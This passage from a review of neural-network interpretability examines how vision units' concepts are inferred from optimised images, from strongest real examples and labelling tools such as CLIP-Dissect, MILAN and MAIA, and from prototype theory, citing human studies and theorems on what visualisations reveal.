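where a_i is the activation of unit i. The table of all these values describes an image's textures fairly well. The diversity term is the negative of the cosine similarity between the tables, added up over all pairs of images, and the search maximises it along with the activation. This has its own cost, because the pressure to be different can add things the unit doesn't respond to, such as stray eyes.

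Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, start the search from photographs instead. The output unit for "grocery store", for example, has to respond both to rows of vegetables and to shop fronts. An ordinary search mixes the colours and parts of the two into one confusing scene. Nguyen et al. start a separate search from each type of photograph that activates the unit, which produces eight images for this one.

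These methods change the view, because the concept of a unit with several preferred images becomes a set of images rather than a single image, and the researcher decides how many to make. One word can describe the set for a unit that responds to many kinds of ball, but there is no ordinary word for the set from another unit in *Feature Visualization*, whose images showed cats, foxes and cars.

### Methods that stay closer to photographs

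The remedies of 2017 suited the networks of the time. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) report that these remedies fail on newer, deeper networks, however many random changes the researcher adds. Their visualisations of all 1,000 ImageNet categories in a vision transformer had far more energy at high spatial frequencies than photographs do.

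Their method, MACO, rules this out by design. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its peaks fall. MACO fixes all the magnitudes at their average over real photographs and searches only for the phases:

φ* = argmax, over all phases φ, of the average of f(τ(F⁻¹(r·e^{iφ})))

Here r is the list of fixed magnitudes, F⁻¹ turns the waves back into an image, and τ is a random crop with added noise. The search still controls phase, which people mainly rely on to recognise objects. There is also no λ to choose.

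Natural magnitudes don't guarantee a natural image, and MACO's pictures often still repeat the same pattern many times. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, address this by giving up maximisation. For a unit in the middle of a network, they take the 50 patches that activate it most, each from a different photograph. They run these patches through the network and record the earlier layers' activations. They then adjust a new image until it produces a similar distribution of activations in each channel.

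VITAL compares two spreads by sorting both and matching the largest value with the largest, the second with the second, and so on. For example, a channel's activations at three positions might typically be 0.9, 0.1 and 0.0 in the real patches, but 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 in a generated image that repeats a pattern three times. The first pair matches, but the other two differ by 0.7 each, so the method penalises the repetition. VITAL also weights each activation by how much it contributed to the unit's response. Without this weighting, the image for a unit that detects beaks could be full of grass, because birds often stand on grass.

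Görgün and colleagues tested the methods on output units, whose correct concepts are known. They checked whether the network and CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, each put the images in the intended category. The table below shows the results for ResNet-50. It includes DeepInversion, an older method that also uses feature statistics but works only for output units.

| Images | Correct according to the network | Correct according to CLIP |
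|---|---|---|
| Fourier method of 2017 | 21.3% | 6.7% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 29.9% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% |
| Real photographs | not reported | 69.1% |

An image can activate the "tiger" unit strongly and some other output unit even more. This is why the figures in the first column can be low even though the search maximised the category's own unit.

Units inside the network have no known right answer to check against, so Görgün and colleagues compared activations. For 90 units, they measured how often a synthetic image activated its unit more than one of the unit's 50 strongest photographs. VITAL's images did so about 56% of the time. The Fourier method and MACO, which both try to maximise activation, managed only 31% and 26%. Other researchers have found synthetic images with much higher activations than any photograph, so the outcome seems to depend on the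 settings. A visualisation is only the best image that a particular search found, so calling it "the image that excites the unit most" assumes that the search succeeded.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* that even a perfect search can mislead, because the most probable outcome can be very different from a typical one. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time and we toss it 1,000 times, the most probable sequence is 1,000 heads, but a typical sequence has about 600. Images have many more than 1,000 dimensions, so the image with the best combined score for activation and naturalness can be just as unusual.

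They therefore describe a unit by a distribution of images. Let p be the distribution of natural images. The aim is to find the distribution q that stays as close to p as possible while its average activation reaches a target m:

minimise KL(q‖p), subject to E_q[f(x)] ≥ m

KL(q‖p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(q(x)/p(x)) over images drawn from q. It is zero when the two distributions are the same. The solution has a simple form:

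q(x) = p(x)·e^{βf(x)} / Z

The formula multiplies each image's natural frequency by a factor that grows with the image's activation. Z makes the probabilities add up to 1, and β is larger for higher targets.

Suppose the invented lamp unit has an activation of 5 on its 60 strong images, 1 on the 400 weak ones and 0 on the rest. With β = 1, the strong images rise from 0.6% of the dataset to 46% of q. With β = 2, they make up 99%. As β grows further, q shrinks to only the images that excite the unit most, so the older view is the extreme case of this one. The unit doesn't determine β, but the choice of β affects what a viewer sees.

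Zhou and colleagues draw images from q using a diffusion model, which turns noise into an image in many small steps, and nudge each step towards higher activation. They tested this on 100 features of DINOv3, a recent vision model. Four people rated how clearly each set of four images conveyed a shared concept, from 1 to 4, without knowing which method had made the images. The new method averaged 2.92 and MACO averaged 1.92, at similar levels of activation.

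That is a clear improvement in legibility, but the features were learned combinations of units, so the result may not apply to single units. The old doubt about where the details come from also applies, because the images were made with a generator. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that it may favour natural-looking images and miss unnatural patterns that are important in the model. The raters judged whether the images were clear, but didn't have to predict what the feature would respond to.

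### Whether the images help people predict a unit

If a visualisation reveals a unit's concept, someone who studies the visualisation should be able to predict which new images will activate the unit. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw nine images that strongly activate a unit of InceptionV1 and nine that activate it least. These were synthetic images made with the method of Olah and colleagues in some trials and photographs in others. Participants then saw two new photographs, one from each end of the unit's activation range, and chose the one they thought activated the unit more. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

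The researchers had included photographs only as a baseline, but people did better with them than with synthetic images. Ten people were right 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% with photographs, and their correct answers were about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. The gap was wider in a second experiment with 23 people. Experts did no better than beginners, and photographs were more helpful even for units whose visualisations the researchers had picked because they were easy to interpret.

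Supporters of optimisation can reasonably reply that the experiment doesn't test whether participants know what causes the unit to respond. The photographs they studied and the test photographs come from the same source, so they share the same correlations. A participant who concludes "dogs" from photographs that excite a unit responding only to dogs' eyes will still pass, because the test photographs with eyes also show dogs.

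Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested whether these images help people understand what causes a unit to respond. They took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and made two copies, each with a square of 90 by 90 pixels covered up. The square hid the part that contributed most to the activation in one copy and the part that contributed least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that still activated the unit more. To choose well, they needed to know what in the photograph caused the response, which optimising an image to excite the unit is supposed to reveal.

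| Experiment | Synthetic images | Photographs | No examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borowski and colleagues, first experiment | 82% | 92% | near 50% |
| Borowski and colleagues, second experiment | 72% | 91% | not tested |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, covered photographs | 67% | 66% | 60% |

Synthetic images had no real advantage over photographs here, even though this test should have favored them. Mixing the two kinds, or blurring everything but the key part of each photograph, gave about the same result. People did only slightly better with examples than without, and always choosing the copy in which the main object was less hidden would have scored 63%. Two of the researchers took the test and scored at most 6 percentage points higher than the crowd workers. The square was fairly large, so the test may have missed finer knowledge, such as whether a unit responds to an eye or to the face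 around it.

Both experiments used the same network, InceptionV1, from 2014. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the first kind of task with 767 units from nine networks and collected more than 130,000 answers. Photographs were more helpful in every network where they compared the two. People scored about 80% with photographs, and newer or larger networks were no easier to interpret than InceptionV1.

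They then made the task slightly harder for two of the networks by taking the test photographs from around the 99th percentile of activations and the matching point at the low end, instead of from the very ends of the unit's range. With synthetic images, people's scores fell almost to chance, and with photographs they also dropped sharply. This may be the most damaging result for the view, because a photograph that activates a unit more strongly than 99% of other photographs do should surely count as an example of the unit's concept, yet people who had studied the synthetic images could hardly recognise it.

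Newer methods might do better, but the evidence so far is inconclusive. Görgün and colleagues ran a similar choice task with 42 people and nine units inside ResNet-50. People were right 95% of the time with VITAL's images, 89% with MACO's and 87% with the Fourier method's. If each person judged three units per method, VITAL's lead over MACO is about 8 answers out of 126. The Fourier method's high score suggests that the task was easy. Neither this study nor the 2026 ratings included photographs as a comparison, so neither shows that synthetic images now work as well as photographs.

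Human tests are also expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated in 2023 that testing all of InceptionV1's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 answers and cost about $25,000. They published their data so that others could develop automatic measures, and tried two simple ones. Neither the concentration of a unit's activity in one spot nor the rarity of its activity predicted how well people understood it. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* converts a unit's example images into a second model's internal representation, calculates how clear their common theme is, and compares the scores with people's judgements. The scores can show whether the images look coherent, but they don't replace the prediction test, because a unit with coherent images may still respond to many other things.

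### What the maximum reveals about the rest

Knowing where a function is highest generally reveals little about its values elsewhere. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) make this precise in *Don't trust your eyes*. They imagine a user who knows exactly which images give the highest and lowest activations, and the values of those activations, f_max and f_min. This is more than any real visualisation could provide. They ask how well this user can predict the unit's activation f(x) for another image x.

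A user who always guesses the midpoint between f_max and f_min is never wrong by more than (f_max − f_min)/2. The first theorem shows that no strategy can guarantee a smaller error. For any unit and any way of predicting from the visualisation, there is another unit with the same visualisation for which the error reaches (f_max − f_min)/2. This holds even if the user knows that the unit belongs to a trained neural network, that it is made of linear pieces, or that its activation only ever rises as pixels get brighter. The second theorem shows that the user can't be sure of getting even an easier task right, which is to say whether f(x) is closer to f_max or to f_min.

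An example with two pixels, a and b, each between 0 and 1, shows why. Take these two units:

f₁ = 0.99a + 0.01b

f₂ = 0.01a + 0.99b

Both units have their maximum of 1 when both pixels are white, and their minimum of 0 when both are black. The optimised image therefore shows two white pixels for each unit. But if only pixel a is white, the first unit's activation is 0.99 and the second's is 0.01. In this simple case, the search doesn't separate an important cause from a nearly irrelevant one, because it includes anything that raises the activation at all.

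Geirhos and colleagues find a full guarantee in only two of the cases they list, where the unit is constant or is a straight-line function of a single number. No unit in a deep vision network is anywhere near this simple. A user who knows that the activation changes slowly enough from one image to the next can also tell which extreme an image is closer to.

These are worst cases, and real units are evidently easier to interpret, since people scored 82%. The same reasoning applies to photographs, because two units can agree on any finite set of examples and differ everywhere else. The theorems rule out treating a visualisation alone as sufficient evidence. People who use one successfully must be relying on some further assumption, perhaps that a unit responds similarly to images that look similar to people.

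Geirhos and colleagues also tested an ordinary trained network, InceptionV1. If a visualisation of the "cat" output unit shows the features the network uses to recognise cats, it should activate roughly the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do. They measured this similarity on a scale where 1 is typical of two photographs from the same category and 0 is typical of two from different categories. The visualisations scored about 0 through the first two thirds of the layers, so a cat visualisation was no more like a cat photograph there than a photograph of a pizza would be. The similarity rose only in the later layers. Some difference in the early layers is harmless, since the visualisations have strange colours and textures, but it is more worrying in the middle layers, which are supposed to respond to parts of objects. The test covered only output units and one visualisation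 method, so it is a reason for caution about other units but does not show that the same problem affects them.

Someone who can alter a network can also make its visualisations misleading while leaving its behaviour on ordinary images almost unchanged.

### Whether an extreme image can define a concept

If a unit's concept is strictly whatever excites it most, then the concept is the speckled noise that an unrestricted search returns. Nobody accepts this, and Olah and colleagues reject it because such patterns don't occur in real life. That reason is sensible, but it means judging results by their resemblance to real images. The penalties and generators are then ways of getting closer to real images, and VITAL even builds its picture from the statistics of the photographs that excite the unit most.

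A second difficulty is that a concept is a function over all images, and a single picture isn't one. A glowing disc could stand for "lamp", "full moon", "circle" or "something bright on a dark background", which apply to very different sets of photographs, so the viewer has to choose among them. One could add a rule, for example that the concept applies to an image to the degree that the image resembles the disc, but that would define the concept by closeness to a typical case, which is a different view.

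An extreme image is still useful as a source of hypotheses, especially for patterns that no list of concepts contains. If the lamp unit's image has no stand or shade, we can edit the shade out of some lamp photographs and the light out of others, and see which change lowers the activation. The synthetic image helps us choose what to edit, but only the unit's response to the edited photographs supports or refutes the label. Geirhos and colleagues likewise recommend visualisations for exploring a network but not for confirming a claim about it, and advise using them together with real examples.

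## The view that a unit's concept is what its strongest real examples share

Since photographs helped people predict a unit's activity better than synthetic images did, one could define the concept by photographs in the first place. Cao, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *NeurFlow*, do so explicitly. For them, the concept of a unit a is the set of the k image patches that excite it most:

V_a = argmax, over all sets V of k patches from D, of Σ φ_a(v), summed over the patches v in V

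Here φ_a(v) is the unit's activation on patch v. The collection D contains patches of several sizes cut from photographs, so that small patches can show simple patterns and large ones can show whole objects. Nobody has to annotate the photographs or list candidate concepts.

The definition also gives a way to measure whether a concept has changed. Cao and colleagues switch off some units in the previous layer, find the k strongest patches again, and count how many of the old ones remain. If k is 40 and only 5 of the old patches remain, the units they switched off had a large effect on the concept.

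However, a set of patches doesn't sort new images, so it is not yet a concept in the sense of a function c(x). The definition doesn't settle whether a lamp photographed tomorrow falls under the concept. Every unit has k strongest patches, so the definition gives a concept even to a unit that responds to nothing in particular. Because Cao and colleagues take the patches only from images that the network assigns to one category, the same unit can have one concept when they study "bedroom" and another when they study "office". To get to a concept like "lamp", someone has to work out what the patches have in common.

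### People and averages

In 2014, Zhou and colleagues asked crowd workers to name the common theme in a unit's 60 strongest images, showing them only the active region of each. The workers marked the images that didn't fit and assigned the theme to one of six groups, which ranged from simple elements and colours to whole scenes. Every set also contained three images with strongly negative scores, which workers had to mark as misfits before they could submit their answers.

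A unit's precision is the share of images that fit the theme. When Zhou and colleagues counted the kinds of concept in each layer, they included only units with a precision above 75%, which were about 60% of the units. They did not use this threshold to define a detector, but it is a reasonable first requirement. The invented lamp unit, with a precision of 83%, would meet it, but would also meet it with an overly broad theme such as "indoor objects".

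Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, replaced the workers with an average. They take up to 100 image crops that excite the unit to at least 70% of its maximum, and blend them into one picture, the "neuron feature":

NF = (1/N) Σ w_j I_j

where I_j is the j-th crop and w_j is its activation divided by the unit's highest activation. Some of these pictures clearly show a dog's face or a red mushroom. Others are a blur, which means that the crops differ a lot from one another. A blur doesn't mean that the unit lacks a concept, because a unit that responds equally to desk lamps, chandeliers and street lamps would produce one too, and "lamp" would still describe it.

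They also measure how far the crops belong to one category. If N is the number of crops and M is the smallest number of categories that together account for a fixed share of the activation, the class selectivity is (N − M)/(N − 1). It is 1 if a single category is enough, and 0.89 if 100 crops need 12 categories. This measure depends on how the dataset defines its categories. ImageNet has one category for ladybirds but separate ones for many breeds of dog, so a unit that detects dogs perfectly scores lower than one that detects ladybirds perfectly.

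### Turning examples into words

*CLIP-Dissect* made it possible to label thousands of units quickly without annotated images. Its three-step method relies on CLIP, a model that turns an image or a text into a list of numbers and is trained to give an image and its caption similar lists.

1. For each probing image i and each candidate word j, multiply CLIP's two lists entry by entry and add up the results: P_ij = I_i · T_j. The table P then has high values where a word suits an image.
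2. Run the same images through the network under study, and record the unit's average activation on each one.
3. Compare these activations with each word's column in P. The word whose column matches best becomes the label.

The result depends heavily on what "matches best" means in step 3. Cosine similarity, a standard way to compare two lists, works poorly here, probably because it gives too much weight to images that hardly excite the unit. A score based on the strongest examples works better:

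score(t) = log p(t | B) − λ log p(t)

B is the set of images that activate the unit most, p(t | B) is how well the word t fits them, and p(t) is how well it fits images in general. The p(t) term penalises words that fit almost any image. The version that *CLIP-Dissect* recommends weights each image by the probability that it belongs to B, rather than giving B a sharp boundary.

A toy calculation with a single image in B shows the effect of λ. Suppose "animal" has a probability of 0.30 for this image and 0.20 in general, while "spaniel" has 0.20 and 0.01. With λ = 0, "animal" scores higher, at −1.20 against −1.61 for "spaniel". With λ = 0.2, "spaniel" scores higher, at −0.69 against −0.88 for "animal". The researcher who chooses λ therefore partly decides how specific the labels will be before looking at any unit.

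*CLIP-Dissect* can label all units in five layers of ResNet-50 in four minutes, and its labels were a good match for 65.5% of 500 randomly chosen units, but it can only choose labels from a list. MILAN, which Hernandez and others introduced in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), writes a phrase for each unit. For about 20,000 units in seven networks, three people each described what the 15 strongest examples had in common. A captioning model learned from these descriptions, and MILAN ranks the model's proposed phrases with the same kind of score, using λ = 0.2.

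Some of MILAN's phrases, such as "the top boundaries of horizontal objects", are more exact than anything on a typical word list. Others are wrong. It described brass instruments as noodle dishes, and its description of a unit that responds to dog faces and cupcakes left out the cupcakes.

The same paper describes a unit that is active on grass near animals but not on grass alone. Fifteen examples of grass near animals can't establish this, because they would look the same if the unit responded to any grass, or to any animal standing on grass. Ruling out those alternatives requires looking at images that are not among the strongest examples.

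### When several labels fit the same examples

Suppose a unit's nine strongest images all show brown dogs. "Dog", "fur" and "brown" then describe all nine, and so do "animal" and "pet". Nine more brown dogs wouldn't help. We need images for which the labels predict different things:

| Test image | If the concept is "dog" | If it is "fur" | If it is "brown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey hairless dog | active | inactive | inactive |
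| White rabbit | inactive | active | inactive |
| Brown leather sofa | inactive | inactive | active |

If the unit is inactive on all three, its concept may be a combination, such as brown fur.

In *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (2024), Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues automated this kind of test. Their agent, MAIA, is a language model that can view images and write small programs. It usually starts with the unit's 15 strongest examples and proposes an explanation, which it then tests by generating or editing images. For example, it might put a bow tie on a pet and on a child, or add antelope horns to a horse.

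To evaluate the labels, another language model wrote prompts for images that should or shouldn't excite each unit. Images that matched MAIA's labels excited the units more than images that matched MILAN's in all three networks tested, and often as much as images that matched labels from human experts. MAIA still needed supervision, because it tended to look for evidence that confirmed its first hypothesis and to draw conclusions from very few images. When *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) ran MAIA with a newer language model, the first attempt produced no description for about 10 units in one network and 20 in another.

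### Searching for a label with generated images

Two methods from 2026 use generated images in a more fixed procedure. LINE, by Zaigrajew and colleagues, starts with a scoreboard of ten labels: the five ImageNet category names whose photographs activate the unit most, and five random ones. In each of ten rounds, a small language model reads the scoreboard and proposes a new label, which LINE scores by the unit's average activation on five generated pictures. After the last round, the language model also proposes a broader label that summarises the top three. LINE then selects the label with the highest score.

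For the unit whose label changed from "pool table" to "weightlifting", the summary was "table-based exercise". This summary scored lower than "weightlifting", although Zaigrajew and colleagues think it captures the unit's broader theme.

They tested the labels on the *CoSy* benchmark, which measures the chance that a generated picture of the label activates the unit more strongly than an unrelated image does. Guessing would give 0.50. LINE averaged 0.95 and CLIP-Dissect 0.84. In a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, LINE scored 0.94 and CLIP-Dissect 0.74. For about a quarter of units, the winning label came from the language model.

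These scores could be too high, because LINE and the benchmark use the same image generator, and a label might score well because it suits that generator. Zaigrajew and colleagues tested LINE with a different generator, and its scores fell but were still higher than those of the other methods. They also measured how well the labels predicted the units' activity on real photographs, and the correlation for LINE's labels was about twice that for CLIP-Dissect's. LINE's advantage therefore seems real, though the benchmark probably exaggerates it.

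Choosing the label with the highest average activation also favours narrow labels. The invented lamp unit has an activation of 5 on half the lamps and 0 on the others, so pictures of typical lamps would average about 2.5. If the lamps that excite it are the round, lit ones, "round lit lamp" would average 5 and be chosen over "lamp". The narrower label describes the strongest examples better, but a reader would learn less from it about how the unit responds to lamps in general.

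Generated pictures show that a label's subject is enough to excite the unit, but they usually contain other things too. Pictures of weightlifting, for example, also contain gym floors, mirrors and people. Zaigrajew and colleagues therefore used another image model to remove only the labelled object from some photographs. Without the volcano or the steam train, the corresponding unit's activation dropped to nearly zero. This is stronger evidence because the background was still there. In other cases the model failed to remove the object or damaged the picture, so it wasn't clear whether the label was wrong or the edit was bad.

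In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) present a three-stage method that uses generated images to reject labels rather than to search for better ones.

- **Select.** They keep a unit only if the activation at the 99th percentile of the probing images is at least about ten times the median. This removes units that respond to nearly everything at a similar level. For the others, they take the 20 strongest examples.
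- **Hypothesize.** They crop each example to the most active region and sort the crops into groups that look alike. CLIP then picks the two best labels for each group from a list.
- **Verify.** An image generator draws pictures of each label. The activation rate is the share of these pictures that excite the unit more than 99% of the probing images do.

One unit in ResNet-18 had two candidate labels based on its strongest images, "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". On generated pictures, the activation rate was 0.26 for the first label and 0.98 for the second, though both had looked plausible from the strongest images alone.

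The headline result is an average activation rate of 86.29% in ResNet-50, compared with 57.91% for CLIP-Dissect. But the method discards labels that score below the initial average, then recalculates the average from the rest. Doing this to the two labels above raises their average from 0.62 to 0.98 without improving either label. Without the Verify stage, the method scored 72.87%, so almost half of its lead comes from removing low scores. The remaining 15 points are a fairer estimate of how much better its candidate labels are, though they may partly reflect the Select stage, which leaves out units that are hard to describe.

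### Near misses

Real photographs can also narrow the choice of concept if they resemble the strongest examples but don't activate the unit. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* notes that an earlier method, FALCON, used such images. Only about 20% of single units met FALCON's criteria for a clear explanation, and the method was then applied to groups of units. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to each unit separately.

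For each strong example x⁺, they look for the most similar image on which the unit's activation is below its average μ:

x⁻ = argmax, over images x with a(x) < μ, of φ(x⁺) · φ(x)

Here a(x) is the unit's activation on image x, and φ(x) is CLIP's embedding of x, scaled to length 1. If a unit responds to cartons and many of its strongest examples show a cat in a carton, the near misses will mostly be cats without cartons.

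Near misses are first used to propose labels. Bouanani and colleagues studied 200 features, each a learned combination of units. They gave a language model that can view images a grid of nine strong examples of each feature, with or without a second grid of nine near misses, and asked for three labels per feature. Adding the near misses raised the number of different labels from 390 to 529 out of 600. For one feature, the strong examples showed women in many settings and the near misses showed mostly men. The labels proposed with the near misses consistently mentioned women instead of the activity.

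The second use is to choose between labels. The method subtracts from each strong example what it has in common with its near miss:

v = φ(x⁺) − γ (φ(x⁺) · φ(x⁻)) φ(x⁻)

with γ between 0 and 1. To see how this works, suppose CLIP used only two numbers, one for "carton" and one for "cat". A photograph of a cat in a carton might be (0.6, 0.8), and its near miss, a cat on a sofa, (0, 1). Their product is 0.8. Without subtraction, "cat" wins by 0.8 to 0.6. With γ = 0.5 we subtract (0, 0.4) and get (0.6, 0.4), so "carton" wins. With γ = 1 we get (0.6, 0), and the cat is gone altogether. The method adds up these results over all pairs, with more weight on examples that excite the unit more, and picks the label closest to the total.

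Bouanani and colleagues scored a label by the unit's average activation on generated pictures of what the label names, as a percentage of the unit's highest activation on any probing image. The results below are for 200 units of ResNet-50, with γ = 1.

| Candidate labels | SemanticLens | CLIP-Dissect | Contrastive Semantic Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category names only | 28.2% | 31.1% | 34.4% |
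| Plus labels proposed from strong examples | 32.4% | 36.4% | 39.1% |
| Plus labels proposed from strong examples and near misses | 34.1% | 38.9% | 41.2% |

Each figure has a standard error of about 2 points, so small differences mean little. Near misses gave a statistically clear advantage in choosing among category names once the results for four models were pooled. But better candidates helped more than a better way of choosing among them. CLIP-Dissect with the longest list did better than Contrastive Semantic Projection with only category names.

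In one case, a single strong example was enough to decide between competing labels. Other methods labelled a feature "spider" or "garden spider" because nearly all of its strongest images show one, but the new method chose "spider web". The fifth-strongest image shows a web without a spider, so only "spider web" fits it. The other top images show both, so someone who looked at only the top four would have had no reason to prefer either label.

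Subtraction can also remove part of the right concept. For a feature that responds to elephants, the near misses were other animals in the same surroundings. Subtracting them removed most of the animal part of the concept, and the method chose "elephant tree", a plant. With γ = 0.5 it chose "African elephant". The problem was worse for photographs of skin, where CLIP represented the near misses and the strong examples almost identically. With γ = 1 and only the eight diagnoses as labels, the method scored worse than all the others, but with γ = 0.5 and labels proposed with the help of near misses, it scored best. Bouanani and colleagues have no general rule for choosing γ.

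The carton example has a similar difficulty. If the unit responds only to cats in cartons, both cats without cartons and empty cartons would be near misses. If the dataset has cats without cartons but no empty cartons, the method will subtract the cats and return "carton", which is too broad.

If near misses help to decide between "cat" and "carton", the concept is what distinguishes the strongest examples from similar images, and no longer simply what those examples share. This seems to be an improvement, since any nine photographs share countless properties. But a supporter of the view then has to say which other images count, because the strongest examples don't determine the concept by themselves.

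### How many examples, and from which dataset

The value of k matters too. For the invented lamp unit, raising k from 60 to 100 adds 40 weakly active images without lamps, and the share of lamps drops from 83% to 50%. A smaller k avoids this but leaves more labels that fit. Yan and colleagues give a formula for how far a measured precision can be from the true one:

margin = √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

where n is the number of images that switch the unit on and δ is the accepted risk of a larger error. With δ = 0.05, the margin is 45 percentage points for 9 images and 18 for 60. If the label is the best of 1,000 candidates, the margin for 60 images grows to 30 points, because with so many candidates some will fit by luck. These are worst-case margins, and typical errors are smaller. They also assume that new images come from the same source as the old ones.

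The best number of examples, k, depends on the method. Bouanani and colleagues got the best results with 30 to 40 examples for their own method and usually 10 or 20 for SemanticLens and CLIP-Dissect. Going from 30 to 100 examples lowered the score by 14% for SemanticLens in ResNet-50, but by only 4% for their method, which gives weaker examples less weight. Cao and colleagues report that *NeurFlow*'s performance hardly depends on k. That is reassuring for tracing how units influence one another, which is their purpose, but a patch set can serve that purpose equally well whether we call it "dog" or "fur".

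A fixed k also covers a smaller share of a unit's strongly activating images in a larger dataset. In a dataset 100 times larger with the same mix of images, the lamp unit would be strongly active on 6,000 images. The top 60 would be the strongest 1% of those and might all show a single type of lamp.

The dataset's contents matter even more, because a concept that never appears in the dataset can't be among the strongest examples. *DUNE* (2026), which separates the different things that excite a polysemantic unit, therefore lets the user choose a dataset to suit the task. *CLIP-Dissect* measured the effect on output units, whose correct names are known. With 20,000 candidate words, the similarity in meaning between the labels and the correct names was 0.53 when the probing images came from ImageNet, the network's training set. It was 0.39 with Broden and 0.37 with CIFAR-100, a set of small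 images in 100 categories.

Yan and colleagues suggest reporting a set of labels instead of a single one. They use the labels from their resamples to build a set that contains the best label with a chosen probability. For the unit with the brown dogs, the set might be "dog" and "fur". Reporting both is more honest than picking one. But if every furry thing in the dataset is a dog, resampling can't narrow the set.

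## The view that a unit measures closeness to a typical case

Even a good set of strong examples doesn't show how a unit responds to a photograph that differs from all of them. One view is that the unit compares every input with a typical case, and its activation falls as inputs become less typical. Many psychologists think human concepts work roughly this way, and some researchers build vision networks whose units do exactly this.

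### Prototypes, definitions and exemplars

On the traditional account, a concept is defined by conditions that all its members meet and nothing else does. In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues argued that everyday concepts are looser. *Introducing the structural bases of typicality effects in deep learning* (Vidal Pino, Nascimento and Campos, 2021) illustrates their theory with birds. A pigeon is a typical bird because it flies, has feathers and a beak, lays eggs and builds a nest. A penguin has only some of these features, so it is less typical.

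Members of a category can also resemble one another without all sharing any one feature. If four things have the features AB, BC, CD and DE, each shares a feature with at least one other, but no feature is common to all four. A list of required features could not define such a category. Rosch proposed instead that people judge membership by similarity to a prototype, the category's most typical case. Membership is then a matter of degree, and the category's edges can be blurred.

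A simple computer model of this compares an object x with the prototype p_c of each category c and picks the closest:

category of x = argmin, over all categories c, of d(x, p_c)

where d is a distance. This rule never leaves anything out. If the only categories are lamps, beds and chairs, the full moon will probably count as a lamp. Wang, Yang and Pan (2024), in *Visual Knowledge in the Big Model Era*, therefore define a visual concept by a prototype and a scope, which is the amount of variation the concept allows. Apples can be red, green or yellow, and round or oval, but something whose shape differs too much may be a pear. They argue that classic prototype theory has no such limit.

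A third possibility is that people remember many individual examples, called exemplars, instead of one summary. Suppose someone has seen four lamps, with heights of 30, 40, 150 and 160 cm. A new lamp of 95 cm exactly matches their average height, so it is as typical as possible by that measure, but it is unusual compared with the exemplars because its height differs from each of theirs by at least 55 cm. Wang and colleagues treat the two approaches as versions of one model that differ in how they obtain the prototypes.

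### What the view implies for a unit

If a unit's activation measures how typical its input is, that would explain some of the invented lamp unit's apparent mistakes. The unit is inactive on 50 of the 100 lamps in the dataset. Perhaps these are unlit lamps or tall floor lamps, which are far from the typical round, lit lamp. The weak response to moons and headlights also makes sense, because they resemble the typical lamp only in some ways.

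However, the moon then scores higher than half of the lamps. A penguin is an atypical bird, but it is still more of a bird than a bat is. So closeness to the typical lamp can't determine whether something is a lamp. A supporter could reply that the unit's concept is "things that look like a round, lit lamp", which the moon fits better than an unlit floor lamp does. This reply is consistent, but a reader who sees only the label "lamp" would not expect that concept.

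### Whether an ordinary unit measures closeness

As a formula, an ordinary unit's activation is max(0, w·h + b). Here h is the list of numbers the unit receives from the previous layer, w is the list of its weights, w·h is the weighted sum, and b is a constant. If the unit stores a typical case anywhere, the natural candidate is w, because w and h are lists of the same size and we can measure the distance between them:

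|h − w|² = |h|² + |w|² − 2w·h

where |h|, the length of h, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Rearranging gives

w·h = (|h|² + |w|² − |h − w|²) / 2

The weights are fixed, so |w|² is the same for every input. If |h|² is also the same for every input, a smaller distance between h and w always means a larger w·h, and the unit ranks the inputs that activate it by their closeness to w. If |h| varies, an input with a large |h| can score highly even when it is far from w.

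The table shows this for a unit with w = (1, 0) and b = 0.

| Input h | Activation | Distance from w | Activation after rescaling h to length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 0.45 |
| (3, 0) | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| (3, 3) | 3 | 3.6 | 0.71 |

The first input matches w exactly and produces an activation of 1, while the last is the farthest from w and produces an activation of 3. Larger inputs such as (100, 100) would activate the unit even more. The unit is on for every input on one side of a flat boundary, however distant, so it has no scope in Wang and colleagues' sense. The input that activates it most is an extreme and need not be typical of anything. Some researchers use the word "prototypes" in a different sense, for optimised images.

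The second row shows another mismatch. The second weight is zero, so the second input has no effect on the activation. In the distance formula, however, a zero means that the second input ought to be zero, and (1, 2) is 2 away from w because it isn't. Vidal Pino and colleagues make a related complaint about plain distance as a measure of typicality. Colour is irrelevant to whether something is a light object, for example, so a difference in colour shouldn't count. They weight each feature j by its relevance ω_j to the category:

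distance from the prototype = Σ ω_j |f_j − μ_j|

where f_j is the object's value for the feature and μ_j is the average over typical members. With relevances of 1 and 0, the input (1, 2) is at distance 0 from w, as it should be. But (3, 0) and (3, 3) are then at distance 2 and still have the highest activation, so the weighting removes only part of the mismatch.

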